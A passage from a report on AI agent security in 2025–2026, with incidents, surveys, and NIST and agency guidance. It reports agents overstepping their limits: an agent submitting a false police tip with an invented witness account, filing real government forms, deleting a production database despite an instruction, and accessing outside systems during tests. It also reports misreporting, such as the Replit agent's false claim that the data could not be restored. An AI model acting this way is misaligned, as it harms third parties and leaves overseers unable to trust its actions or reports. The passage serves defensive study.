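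In another case, Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026) reports that an agent submitted forms to a government website when it should have stopped before submission. Park adds that the agent used the real form because a practice version hadn't opened. Anthropic doesn't name the agency, but Cross (2026), in *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site*, identifies it as the State Department and reports that 20 incomplete visa applications were sent in May and August. If those dates are right, the failure happened again about three months later, which suggests that nobody had noticed it the first time.

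Anthropic judges that the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact. As far as it knows, none involved customer data or its own internal systems. It notified every government agency involved and briefed the White House. It withheld the organisations' names and some details, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Outsiders therefore mostly have to rely on Anthropic's own account of the impact.

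Anthropic has turned off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its security and monitoring measures work. This makes web research harder to evaluate, because such tests are hard to imitate offline and developers normally run them on the live web so that their scores are comparable. Anthropic is also changing its training. It believes that clearer tasks, with the target, permitted actions and network limits specified, might have prevented some of the failures. But as Anthropic acknowledges, users give agents ambiguous tasks every day, and few will write such careful instructions.

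### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

The false homicide tip that Claude sent to Philadelphia police shows how a list of prohibitions can leave a gap. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, was generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page described an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and included a form for tips. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Claude's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but they didn't prohibit submitting forms.

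Claude filled in the form and sent it. It wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near the street named on the page, although the page contained no description of the killer. Claude had been told to perform a task on the page, and completing a form is an obvious one, so the submission can count as a misunderstanding of what the instructions allowed. But it had not been told to invent a witness account. A rule listing the permitted actions, as ClawGuard's rules do, would have blocked the form or sent it to a person for approval, unless form submission was on the list.

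The website marked the tip as spam, and nobody forwarded it to investigators. The police learned of it only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days after the submission. In a statement, they called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable" and stressed that unsolved cases involve "real victims, grieving families". Claude's transcript would have contained the submission, but a transcript helps detection only if a person or program reviews it. If the tip had been more convincing, detectives could have spent much of those 81 days looking for someone who didn't exist.

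### A deleted database and a cloud bill

In the best-known business case, in July 2025, an agent from Replit, a company that provides online programming tools, deleted a production database with live records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software companies, was using the agent to build an application. By his account, he had already told it to make no further changes without permission.

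No outsider had interfered and the instruction was clear, so the deletion was an error rather than a misunderstanding. But the instruction was only text in the agent's context and did not change its access to the database. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and said the deletion should never have been possible. The company began to separate development databases from production ones automatically, so that an agent working on new code couldn't reach live data. It also announced a mode in which the agent can plan and discuss changes without making any. Both measures would have worked whatever the reason for the deletion.

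It is uncertain why the agent acted as it did. When Lemkin asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had "panicked". A model generates such an explanation the same way it generates any other text, so the explanation may not describe what led to the action. The agent also told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data, but he tried and succeeded.

An agent can cause a business to lose money without losing data. The headline of Pogorelec's article on Mandiant's September 2026 report is about a runaway agent's $50,000 cloud bill. Each charge in such a case may be too small to need approval, so a spending limit for the whole task would help where a limit on single purchases might not.

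### Agents as a source of false data

In these incidents, agents also produced false data that other people or systems could have relied on. The tip reached a police department's records, and the incomplete forms reached a government agency. Neither recipient had chosen to use an agent. A company that accepts orders, complaints or job applications through its website may likewise receive them from an agent that misread its task. Checks designed to catch dishonest people may miss such a submission because the agent's user can be a genuine customer with a valid account.

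Agents can also put false data into a company's own systems. Before the deletion, according to Lemkin, Replit's agent had filled a database with about 4,000 people who didn't exist. In simulations, Anthropic has studied agents that altered records, hid a change to a program's code or gave a transcript the wrong label. Because the simulations were designed to bring out such failures, they are weak evidence of how often agents falsify records at work, but they help developers build tests for specific problems, such as a transcript label that doesn't match the contents.

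Agents' reports on their own work are a less obvious source of error. Suppose a company asks an agent to speed up the matching of invoices to purchase orders, and the agent reports that matching now takes half the time. If the agent timed only the simplest invoices, its report overstates the improvement. A manager without separate measurements is unlikely to notice.

An agent's inaccurate report is more dangerous when the next decision depends on it. If an invoice agent writes "all 40 suppliers paid" after only 38 payments have gone through, another agent may close all 40 accounts. The second agent would find the error if it checked the bank's records instead of relying on the message. A company can therefore check an agent's report of an action against the system where the action was supposed to happen. This doesn't work for statements that have no independent record, such as a judgement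 that a supplier seems reliable.

### How much the incidents reveal about ordinary use

Some of the most serious incidents come from tests with unusual conditions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems. In each, the model was doing a cybersecurity exercise and had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes the accidental internet connection to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner. The models also ran without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic includes in its released products.

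The neuroscientist Anil Seth, quoted by Fortune (2026) in August, objects to describing such agents as "going rogue" because they were doing what people had told them to do. His objection is largely right about the task, but it doesn't fully explain the behaviour. When Anthropic altered one transcript to make it clearer that the model wasn't in a simulation, Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm but still took offensive actions. In some of the original incidents, however, the model had tried to stop the task.

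Two other cases from 2026 also happened during tests. During an evaluation, an OpenAI model gained access to the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In a test by the UK AI Security Institute, an agent tried to contact real people. KRDO reports that Anthropic called the conditions of that test "deliberately permissive".

Anthropic concluded in September that the behaviour in its four incidents was unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody instructs Claude to carry out a cyberattack. That conclusion became slightly less reassuring in October, when Anthropic reported that Claude had also run commands on other people's servers during harmless tasks. Anthropic considers these cases significantly less severe than the four incidents, and nothing in its account contradicts that. They are also more relevant than the four incidents to a company that wants to know how an invoice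 agent might misbehave.

These incidents don't give a usable failure rate. Anthropic found the first three cybersecurity incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts, but that scan missed a set of transcripts containing the fourth. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, of which an automated first stage flagged 9.2 million for Claude to review, and found no others as serious. Three incidents in 141,000 transcripts is one in 47,000, while four in 481 million is about one in 120 million. The first rate covers only tests in which the model was asked to carry out an attack, and the second includes many transcripts in which the model had no way to reach an outside system, so neither reflects ordinary office use.

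Anthropic's monitoring of Mythos Preview gives a better indication of how often this happens in everyday work. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of the model's system card, reports that monitors found the model getting around a restriction in fewer than 0.01 per cent of completions and transferring data without authorisation in fewer than 0.0002 per cent. If a completion is a single response from the model, a long task may contain hundreds of them. If the rate were 0.01 per cent and responses were independent, about 2 per cent of tasks with 200 responses would include at least one workaround. The true figure could be much lower, because 0.01 per cent is an upper limit and workarounds probably cluster in tasks where something is blocking the agent. It could also be higher, because monitors can miss some workarounds.

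Nobody knows how many tasks agents carry out overall or how many of their errors go unnoticed. Published cases depend on what developers look for and choose to disclose. Fortune notes that OpenAI disclosed six reports of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour in September. Cross reports that in October a White House task force demanded that AI companies immediately disclose unauthorised behaviour by their agents. A rise in reported incidents after that date could therefore reflect more disclosure rather than worse agents.

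A company can count its own agents' tasks, so it can estimate how often they take unwanted actions. If reviewers examine the full records of 3,000 randomly chosen tasks and find no unwanted action, they can be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below about one in a thousand. This estimate applies only to the model, tools and kinds of task in the sample, and only if the reviewers would have recognised an unwanted action.

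## What organisations report and what authorities advise

A company can review a sample of its agents' tasks only if it knows which agents it runs and has kept records of what they did. In 2026 surveys, many security staff said their companies couldn't fully see or audit what their agents do. Government agencies and AI developers have published advice on running agents safely, but they disagree about how much companies should let agents do.

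### What security staff report

Zorz (2026), in *AI agent permissions are outrunning security*, reports on a survey in which 70 per cent of organisations let agents act without a person's sign-off, but only 49 per cent could audit every action. If both figures cover the same organisations, at least 21 per cent allow unapproved actions and can't audit everything their agents do. The 70 per cent figure alone is a poor measure of danger, because it could include organisations whose agents sort emails without approval as well as those whose agents pay suppliers.

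Even fewer executives, 21 per cent, reported complete visibility into their agents' permissions, tool use or data access, according to Help Net Security's *AI went from assistant to autonomous actor and security never caught up*. The article also says that 80 per cent of organisations reported risky behaviour by agents, such as unauthorised access to systems. The figures come from a briefing by the AIUC-1 Consortium, the group behind a security standard for agents, and the article gives no sample size. The word "complete" lowers the first figure, since an executive whose staff can see nine in ten tool calls would have to answer no.

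The security company Trellix surveyed 600 chief information security officers. Pogorelec (2026), in *Most companies count AI agents as insiders*, reports that insider risk from agents had appeared at 95 per cent of their companies, and that detection and response took 15 hours on average. The officers also worried about their own liability. If the sample was random, the margin of error on the 95 per cent is about two points either way. The larger uncertainty is what "insider risk" covers. The figure doesn't show how many companies lost anything, because the term could mean anything from a data leak to an agent that has an employee's access.

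Mascellino reports in *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (2026) that 65 per cent of enterprises surveyed by the research firm EMA had seen agents act beyond their intended scope. Quite reliable agents could still produce this result, because even a rare failure becomes likely over enough tasks. The share of enterprises that have ever seen such a failure therefore depends on how heavily they use agents as well as how often the agents fail.

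Counts of agents depend on the definition. *AI Agent Security & Identity*, a questionnaire for a 2027 survey of practitioners, describes agents as "automated, non-human systems acting on behalf of users or processes". A conventional program that pays invoices by fixed rules fits this description, so a company could report more than 100 agents without running a language model. Another question is about how the number has grown over the past year. The answers, which run from "stable" to "growing faster than we can track or govern", combine the speed of growth with how well the company controls it, so a company whose agents are multiplying quickly but according to plan has no suitable answer.

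Palo Alto Networks and Splunk also found in the autumn that companies struggle to track or oversee their agents (Riley, *Palo Alto Networks report finds organizations struggle to track and secure AI*, 2026; Palmer, *AI Agent Adoption Creates Risk as Oversight Struggles to Keep Pace*, 2026). Like Trellix, both companies sell security products, and a large problem helps them do so. Even in an honest survey, a vendor can choose the questions, the definition of an agent and the result for the headline. Security staff have an interest too, because evidence of a problem can help them get a bigger budget.

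Zeltser and Sounil Yu surveyed more than 300 security professionals about how they secure AI. *My Favorite Findings From the AI Security Decisions Report* (Zeltser, 2026) reports that respondents most often used general-purpose tools and processes they already had, followed by features built into AI and cloud services, then in-house controls, and lastly products made specifically for AI security. The ranking reflects what organisations use and does not measure how well it works.

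### The US consultation

In January 2026, NIST asked companies and researchers for evidence on agent security, with comments due by 9 March. Its questions covered:

- threats to agents, and whether these slow adoption;
- protective measures, including existing practices that may not suit agents;
- ways to assess an agent's security and detect incidents;
- limits on where agents can act, and ways to undo unwanted actions;
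- priorities for research and government action.

NIST restricted the request to agents that can make lasting changes outside themselves, which leaves out chatbots that only answer questions.

In *Securing AI Agent Systems*, a review for the Technology Policy Institute, Wallsten and Lam (2026) count more than 80 substantive responses to NIST's request for information. NIST published its own overview, *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (AI 800-5), in May. In it, Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026) report wide agreement that agents present new security threats and that concern about these threats hinders adoption. Respondents also agreed that basic security principles still apply but need adapting. They wanted the government to offer implementation guidance, help organisations share information and promote standards.

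This agreement is expert opinion, and the wording of NIST's question may have encouraged it. NIST asked which threats were unique to agents and "distinct from those affecting traditional software systems", so organisations that saw no new threats had less reason to reply. Many respondents also sell agents, identity services or security products.

Security concerns seem to slow some companies' adoption of agents, while others connect agents first and deal with security later. *Response to NIST Request for Information* (2026), by the OpenID Foundation, a non-profit that develops digital identity standards, lists reasons why regulated companies hold back. For example, they can't tell an agent's actions from a person's in their logs, and they find it hard to revoke an agent's permissions. But the Foundation also describes companies that give their identity teams days, not months, to connect an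 agent to internal systems. These teams fall back on API keys, which are fixed passwords for programs.

### Whether the risks are new

According to Wallsten and Lam, respondents most often say that NIST should extend its existing frameworks. Amazon, Microsoft and several trade associations want supplements that explain how established security controls apply to agents.

Greenstadt, Taufer and colleagues (2026) wrote *CRA and CCC’s Response to the Notice of Request for Information* for an association of more than 270 computing research organisations. They argue that existing frameworks are inadequate because they were not designed for adaptive, autonomous software. An agent can respond in so many ways that testers will struggle to find the rare conditions under which it fails. It is also unclear how a person should delegate credentials to an agent. They add that there is no way to audit an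 agent's actions. That claim is too strong, since a company can already log every tool call, although the log may not explain why the agent made it.

The think tank CNAS (2026) takes a middle position, arguing that secure inputs, monitoring and access control are old concerns, but that a company using agents has to trust the software's judgement as well as its execution.

*Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, helps to show where the disagreement lies. The model and the harness can fail in ways that are hard to predict and that traditional security approaches weren't designed to handle. Conventional controls suit the computer environment and the tools, and can also determine how much damage a failure does. For the invoice agent, a payment limit is an old control that works regardless of who or what requests the payment.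 A newer problem is deciding whether renewing a subscription is part of the agent's task, which a list of access rights doesn't specify. Wallsten and Lam mention a similar example from the document-signing company Docusign, in which an agent makes a $1 million renewal without a checkpoint.

Princeton University's *RFC AI Agent Security* states that unreliable behaviour is a security vulnerability even without an attacker. Wallsten and Lam report that the Princeton researchers argue critical infrastructure needs 99.9 to 99.999 per cent reliability. An agent performing 10,000 tasks a month would then fail between ten times a month and once every ten months.

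The dispute affects incident reporting. Anthropic and Microsoft told NIST that the US government's rules on security incidents don't fit an authorised agent that causes harm. If the definition of an incident requires an intruder, the statistics may never include cases where an agent uses a valid account to sign an unwanted contract.

Choosing a standard for identifying agents also has commercial consequences. Several respondents promote their own designs as the basis for identifying agents, and Wallsten and Lam warn that other firms would have to build on whichever design NIST chose. They expect even a voluntary standard to become hard to avoid once courts use it to judge negligence, governments include it in contracts and insurers ask about it.

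### Inherited access and borrowed passwords

In *AI agents don’t create new risk. They inherit it*, Cosgrove (2026) argues that agents amplify existing risks through the access they inherit. Cooke (2026) had argued on the same technology site two days earlier, in *Why agentic AI demands a new approach to enterprise security*, that autonomy introduces new risks.

Companies pass old access problems on to agents. Microsoft's *Least privilege for AI agents* (2026) describes a common pattern in which a team gives an agent a broad "Reader" role because this is quick and the agent only has to look at things. Later the team wants the agent to fix the problems it finds, so it adds write access, which is again broader than the job needs, and rarely reviews the decision. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, reports that some organisations run agents under shared accounts or an employee's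 identity, and that the agents can then inherit all the attached permissions.

An excessive permission can become more dangerous when a company gives it to an agent, so inheritance doesn't account for all of the risk. An employee may never use the extra access, but an agent may use it if it helps to finish a task, and an outsider who can email the agent may be able to steer it into doing so.

The OpenID Foundation considers the most pressing threat to be people's habit of sharing their own passwords, API keys or session cookies with agents. Its members report private equity firms whose assistants use a partner's login to read documents about acquisitions, and insurers whose AI agents decide claims under a human adjuster's name. Members also found access tokens (digital passes that are supposed to be temporary) that were valid for four months in a live system. The Foundation recommends that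 tokens last only minutes for most agent operations.

These reports are anecdotes and include no counts, and the Foundation recommends one of its own standards, OpenID Federation, as part of the solution. However, the Cloud Security Alliance's account makes it more likely that the practice is common.

Suppose a clerk lets the invoice agent log in with her password. The log then records every payment under her name, so if the agent follows a planted instruction, investigators can't tell from the log whether she or the agent made the payment. Software that looks for unusual behaviour also works less well, because two very different users share one account. If the company blocks the account to stop the agent, it also locks out the clerk.

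A separate identity for the agent solves these problems but does not settle whose permissions should apply when the agent serves several people. The Foundation gives the example of an agent in a chat channel whose twelve members have different access rights. If the agent can use only the permissions all twelve share, it may be unable to do much. If it can use any member's permissions, a junior member could obtain a director's files by asking the agent. According to the Foundation, current frameworks have no way to represent such a group.

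### Why the procurement agent's logs look legitimate

Logs can mislead investigators even when an agent has its own identity. The May 2026 guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its Five Eyes partners, including Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a hypothetical case in which an attacker compromises a minor tool and uses a procurement agent's broad permissions to approve payments. The company had checked those permissions only once, when it deployed the agent. The attack takes longer to detect because the log shows the agent's trusted identity.

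Nothing in the log has to be false. Two payments in this scenario might produce these records:

| Record | Genuine payment | Attacker's payment |
|---|---|---|
| Account | Procurement agent | Procurement agent |
| Credential | Valid | Valid |
| Permission check | Passed | Passed |
| Action | Approve payment | Approve payment |
| Person and task | A buyer's request to pay for an approved order | None, or a task that doesn't involve this payment |
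| Source of the bank account number | Vendor record | Output of the compromised tool |

Companies can't distinguish a genuine payment from one an attacker caused if their log contains only the account, credential, permission check and action. In its August guide, OpenAI asks companies to record more, including who started the task, the relevant context, the tool action and its destination, any approvals, and the result. Even a record of the person and task may not be enough, because an attacker can wait for a genuine payment task and change only the account number. In that case, only the recorded source of the number would differ.

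The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also advise companies to give agents no write access to logs, and to hold any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it. These measures would stop the software-update agent in one of their scenarios from deleting the firewall logs.

More detailed logs have drawbacks. The agencies acknowledge that long chains of reasoning and large contexts produce huge, repetitive logs in which investigators struggle to find what matters. OpenAI warns that storing prompts and documents can create privacy obligations and leak data, and recommends keeping references and decisions while minimising sensitive content. But the content a company leaves out may include the sentence that misled the agent. One compromise is to log a reference to the exact version of each document and store the document itself under tighter access rules.

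### Low-risk tasks or wider autonomy

The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. They also suggest that a company consider whether it needs an agent at all, since simplifying or dropping a low-value process may carry less risk.

OpenAI describes an approach in which a company starts by giving an agent a clearly defined purpose and limited access, then considers adding capabilities as it gains evidence that the limits work. Before each expansion, the security team documents how the agent could fail or be abused, what could influence its decisions and which sensitive actions need approval. The team also confirms that someone has authorised the additional access and that monitoring and recovery will still work.

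A company following the agencies' advice would probably keep its invoice agent away from payments, because paying suppliers is hard to describe as low-risk and non-sensitive. It might let the agent sort invoices or flag missing order numbers. Under OpenAI's guide, the agent could process routine invoices but would need separate approval for any new commitment, such as the subscription renewal.

The agencies' document is less restrictive in its details than in its main advice. It recommends deploying agents in phases and gradually increasing their access and autonomy. For high-stakes actions, it recommends requiring both agreement among several agents and a person's approval, which would be of little use if every agent stayed on low-risk tasks. The agencies also link their caution to the current state of security practices, standards and evaluation methods, so they may relax it as these mature.

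A more substantial disagreement is over whether a company can get good enough evidence to expand an agent's role. The agencies say results of existing evaluations may change with small differences in wording and only partly reflect real conditions, which makes reliable validation "nearly impossible". If so, a company may be unable to show that its agent is ready for a larger role. OpenAI's approach partly avoids this problem by testing the controls as well as the agent. The company plants a malicious instruction and checks whether the payment system refuses the payment. This is easier than establishing whether a model will always judge an invoice correctly, but the test covers only the effects for which the company has built a control.

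OpenAI sells agents, so it benefits when companies use them more widely. The agencies have the opposite incentive, because part of their job is to prevent security failures and they lose nothing when a company gives up useful automation.

### Shared advice and the evidence for it

On practical measures, the agencies and OpenAI mostly agree. Both documents argue largely from hypothetical examples, so much of the evidence for their advice has to come from elsewhere:

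| Shared advice | What it means for the invoice agent | Main support |
|---|---|---|
| Separate identity for each agent | Its own account, linked to the clerk who assigned the task | Expert judgement, and reports from OpenID Foundation members |
| Narrow, short-lived permissions | Access to one payment run, which expires afterwards | Incidents, including Cline and Salesloft Drift |
| Distrust of retrieved content | An invoice can't authorise its own payment | Laboratory tests and demonstrations on commercial products |
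| Logs that link an action to a person and task | A record of who requested each payment and why | Mostly expert judgement, with some support from investigations |
| Ways to stop the agent and revoke its access | Ending the task and cancelling its credentials | Expert judgement, and Cline's failure to delete the right token |
| Ways to reverse an action | Restoring an altered vendor record | Expert judgement, and the Replit customer's recovered database |

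OpenAI explains how narrow, short-lived permissions could work. When a clerk assigns a task to an agent, the company's systems issue a token that identifies the clerk, the agent and the actions the task allows. The agent's software exchanges the token for a credential that works only with a particular resource, such as the payment system, and only for a short time. A credential stolen a week later would no longer work. Expiry gives less protection against a planted instruction that takes effect during the task, so the company still needs a limit on the payment.

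Stopping an agent and revoking its access are separate operations. A token that another service has already received may still work after the company ends the task, and a transfer already under way may still go through after the company revokes the credential. OpenAI therefore advises companies to do both and to verify that the access has ended. Cline's experience supports verifying, because a token it failed to delete still worked when an intruder used it eight days later. OpenAI also recommends rehearsing the response before giving agents broad autonomy, with drills that include a compromised tool and an attempt to send out sensitive data.

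The tests show the limits of some of this advice. The agencies recommend filters for planted instructions but say that input controls can only partly mitigate many common risks. This fits the results of Nasr and colleagues, who defeated every filter they tried. Both documents also recommend that a person approve actions with serious consequences, but reviewers in Anthropic's test missed most of the dangerous commands. That result supports OpenAI's advice to choose approval thresholds carefully and the OpenID Foundation's warning about "consent fatigue". The Foundation recommends that people set rules in advance for whole categories of action, and enforce them outside the agent, instead of approving hundreds of requests one by one.

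Other recommendations rest almost entirely on judgement. For instance, the agencies suggest that redundant agents check one another's work. This could catch random errors, but two agents that use the same model and read the same misleading invoice may well make the same mistake. The agencies also propose trust scores that fall when an agent behaves unusually. Such a score wouldn't have helped in their procurement scenario unless the system recognised the attacker's payments as unusual.

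For now, organisations also rely on judgement when deciding whether to limit agents to low-risk tasks or give them wider autonomy. Sanmi Koyejo, who leads Stanford's Trustworthy AI Research Lab, told Help Net Security that no large long-term studies yet compare incident rates under specific technical controls with those under broader governance frameworks. A study comparing cautious and ambitious adopters would also be hard to interpret, because companies that restrict their agents probably differ in other ways too. For example, they may look for incidents more carefully and therefore report more of them.
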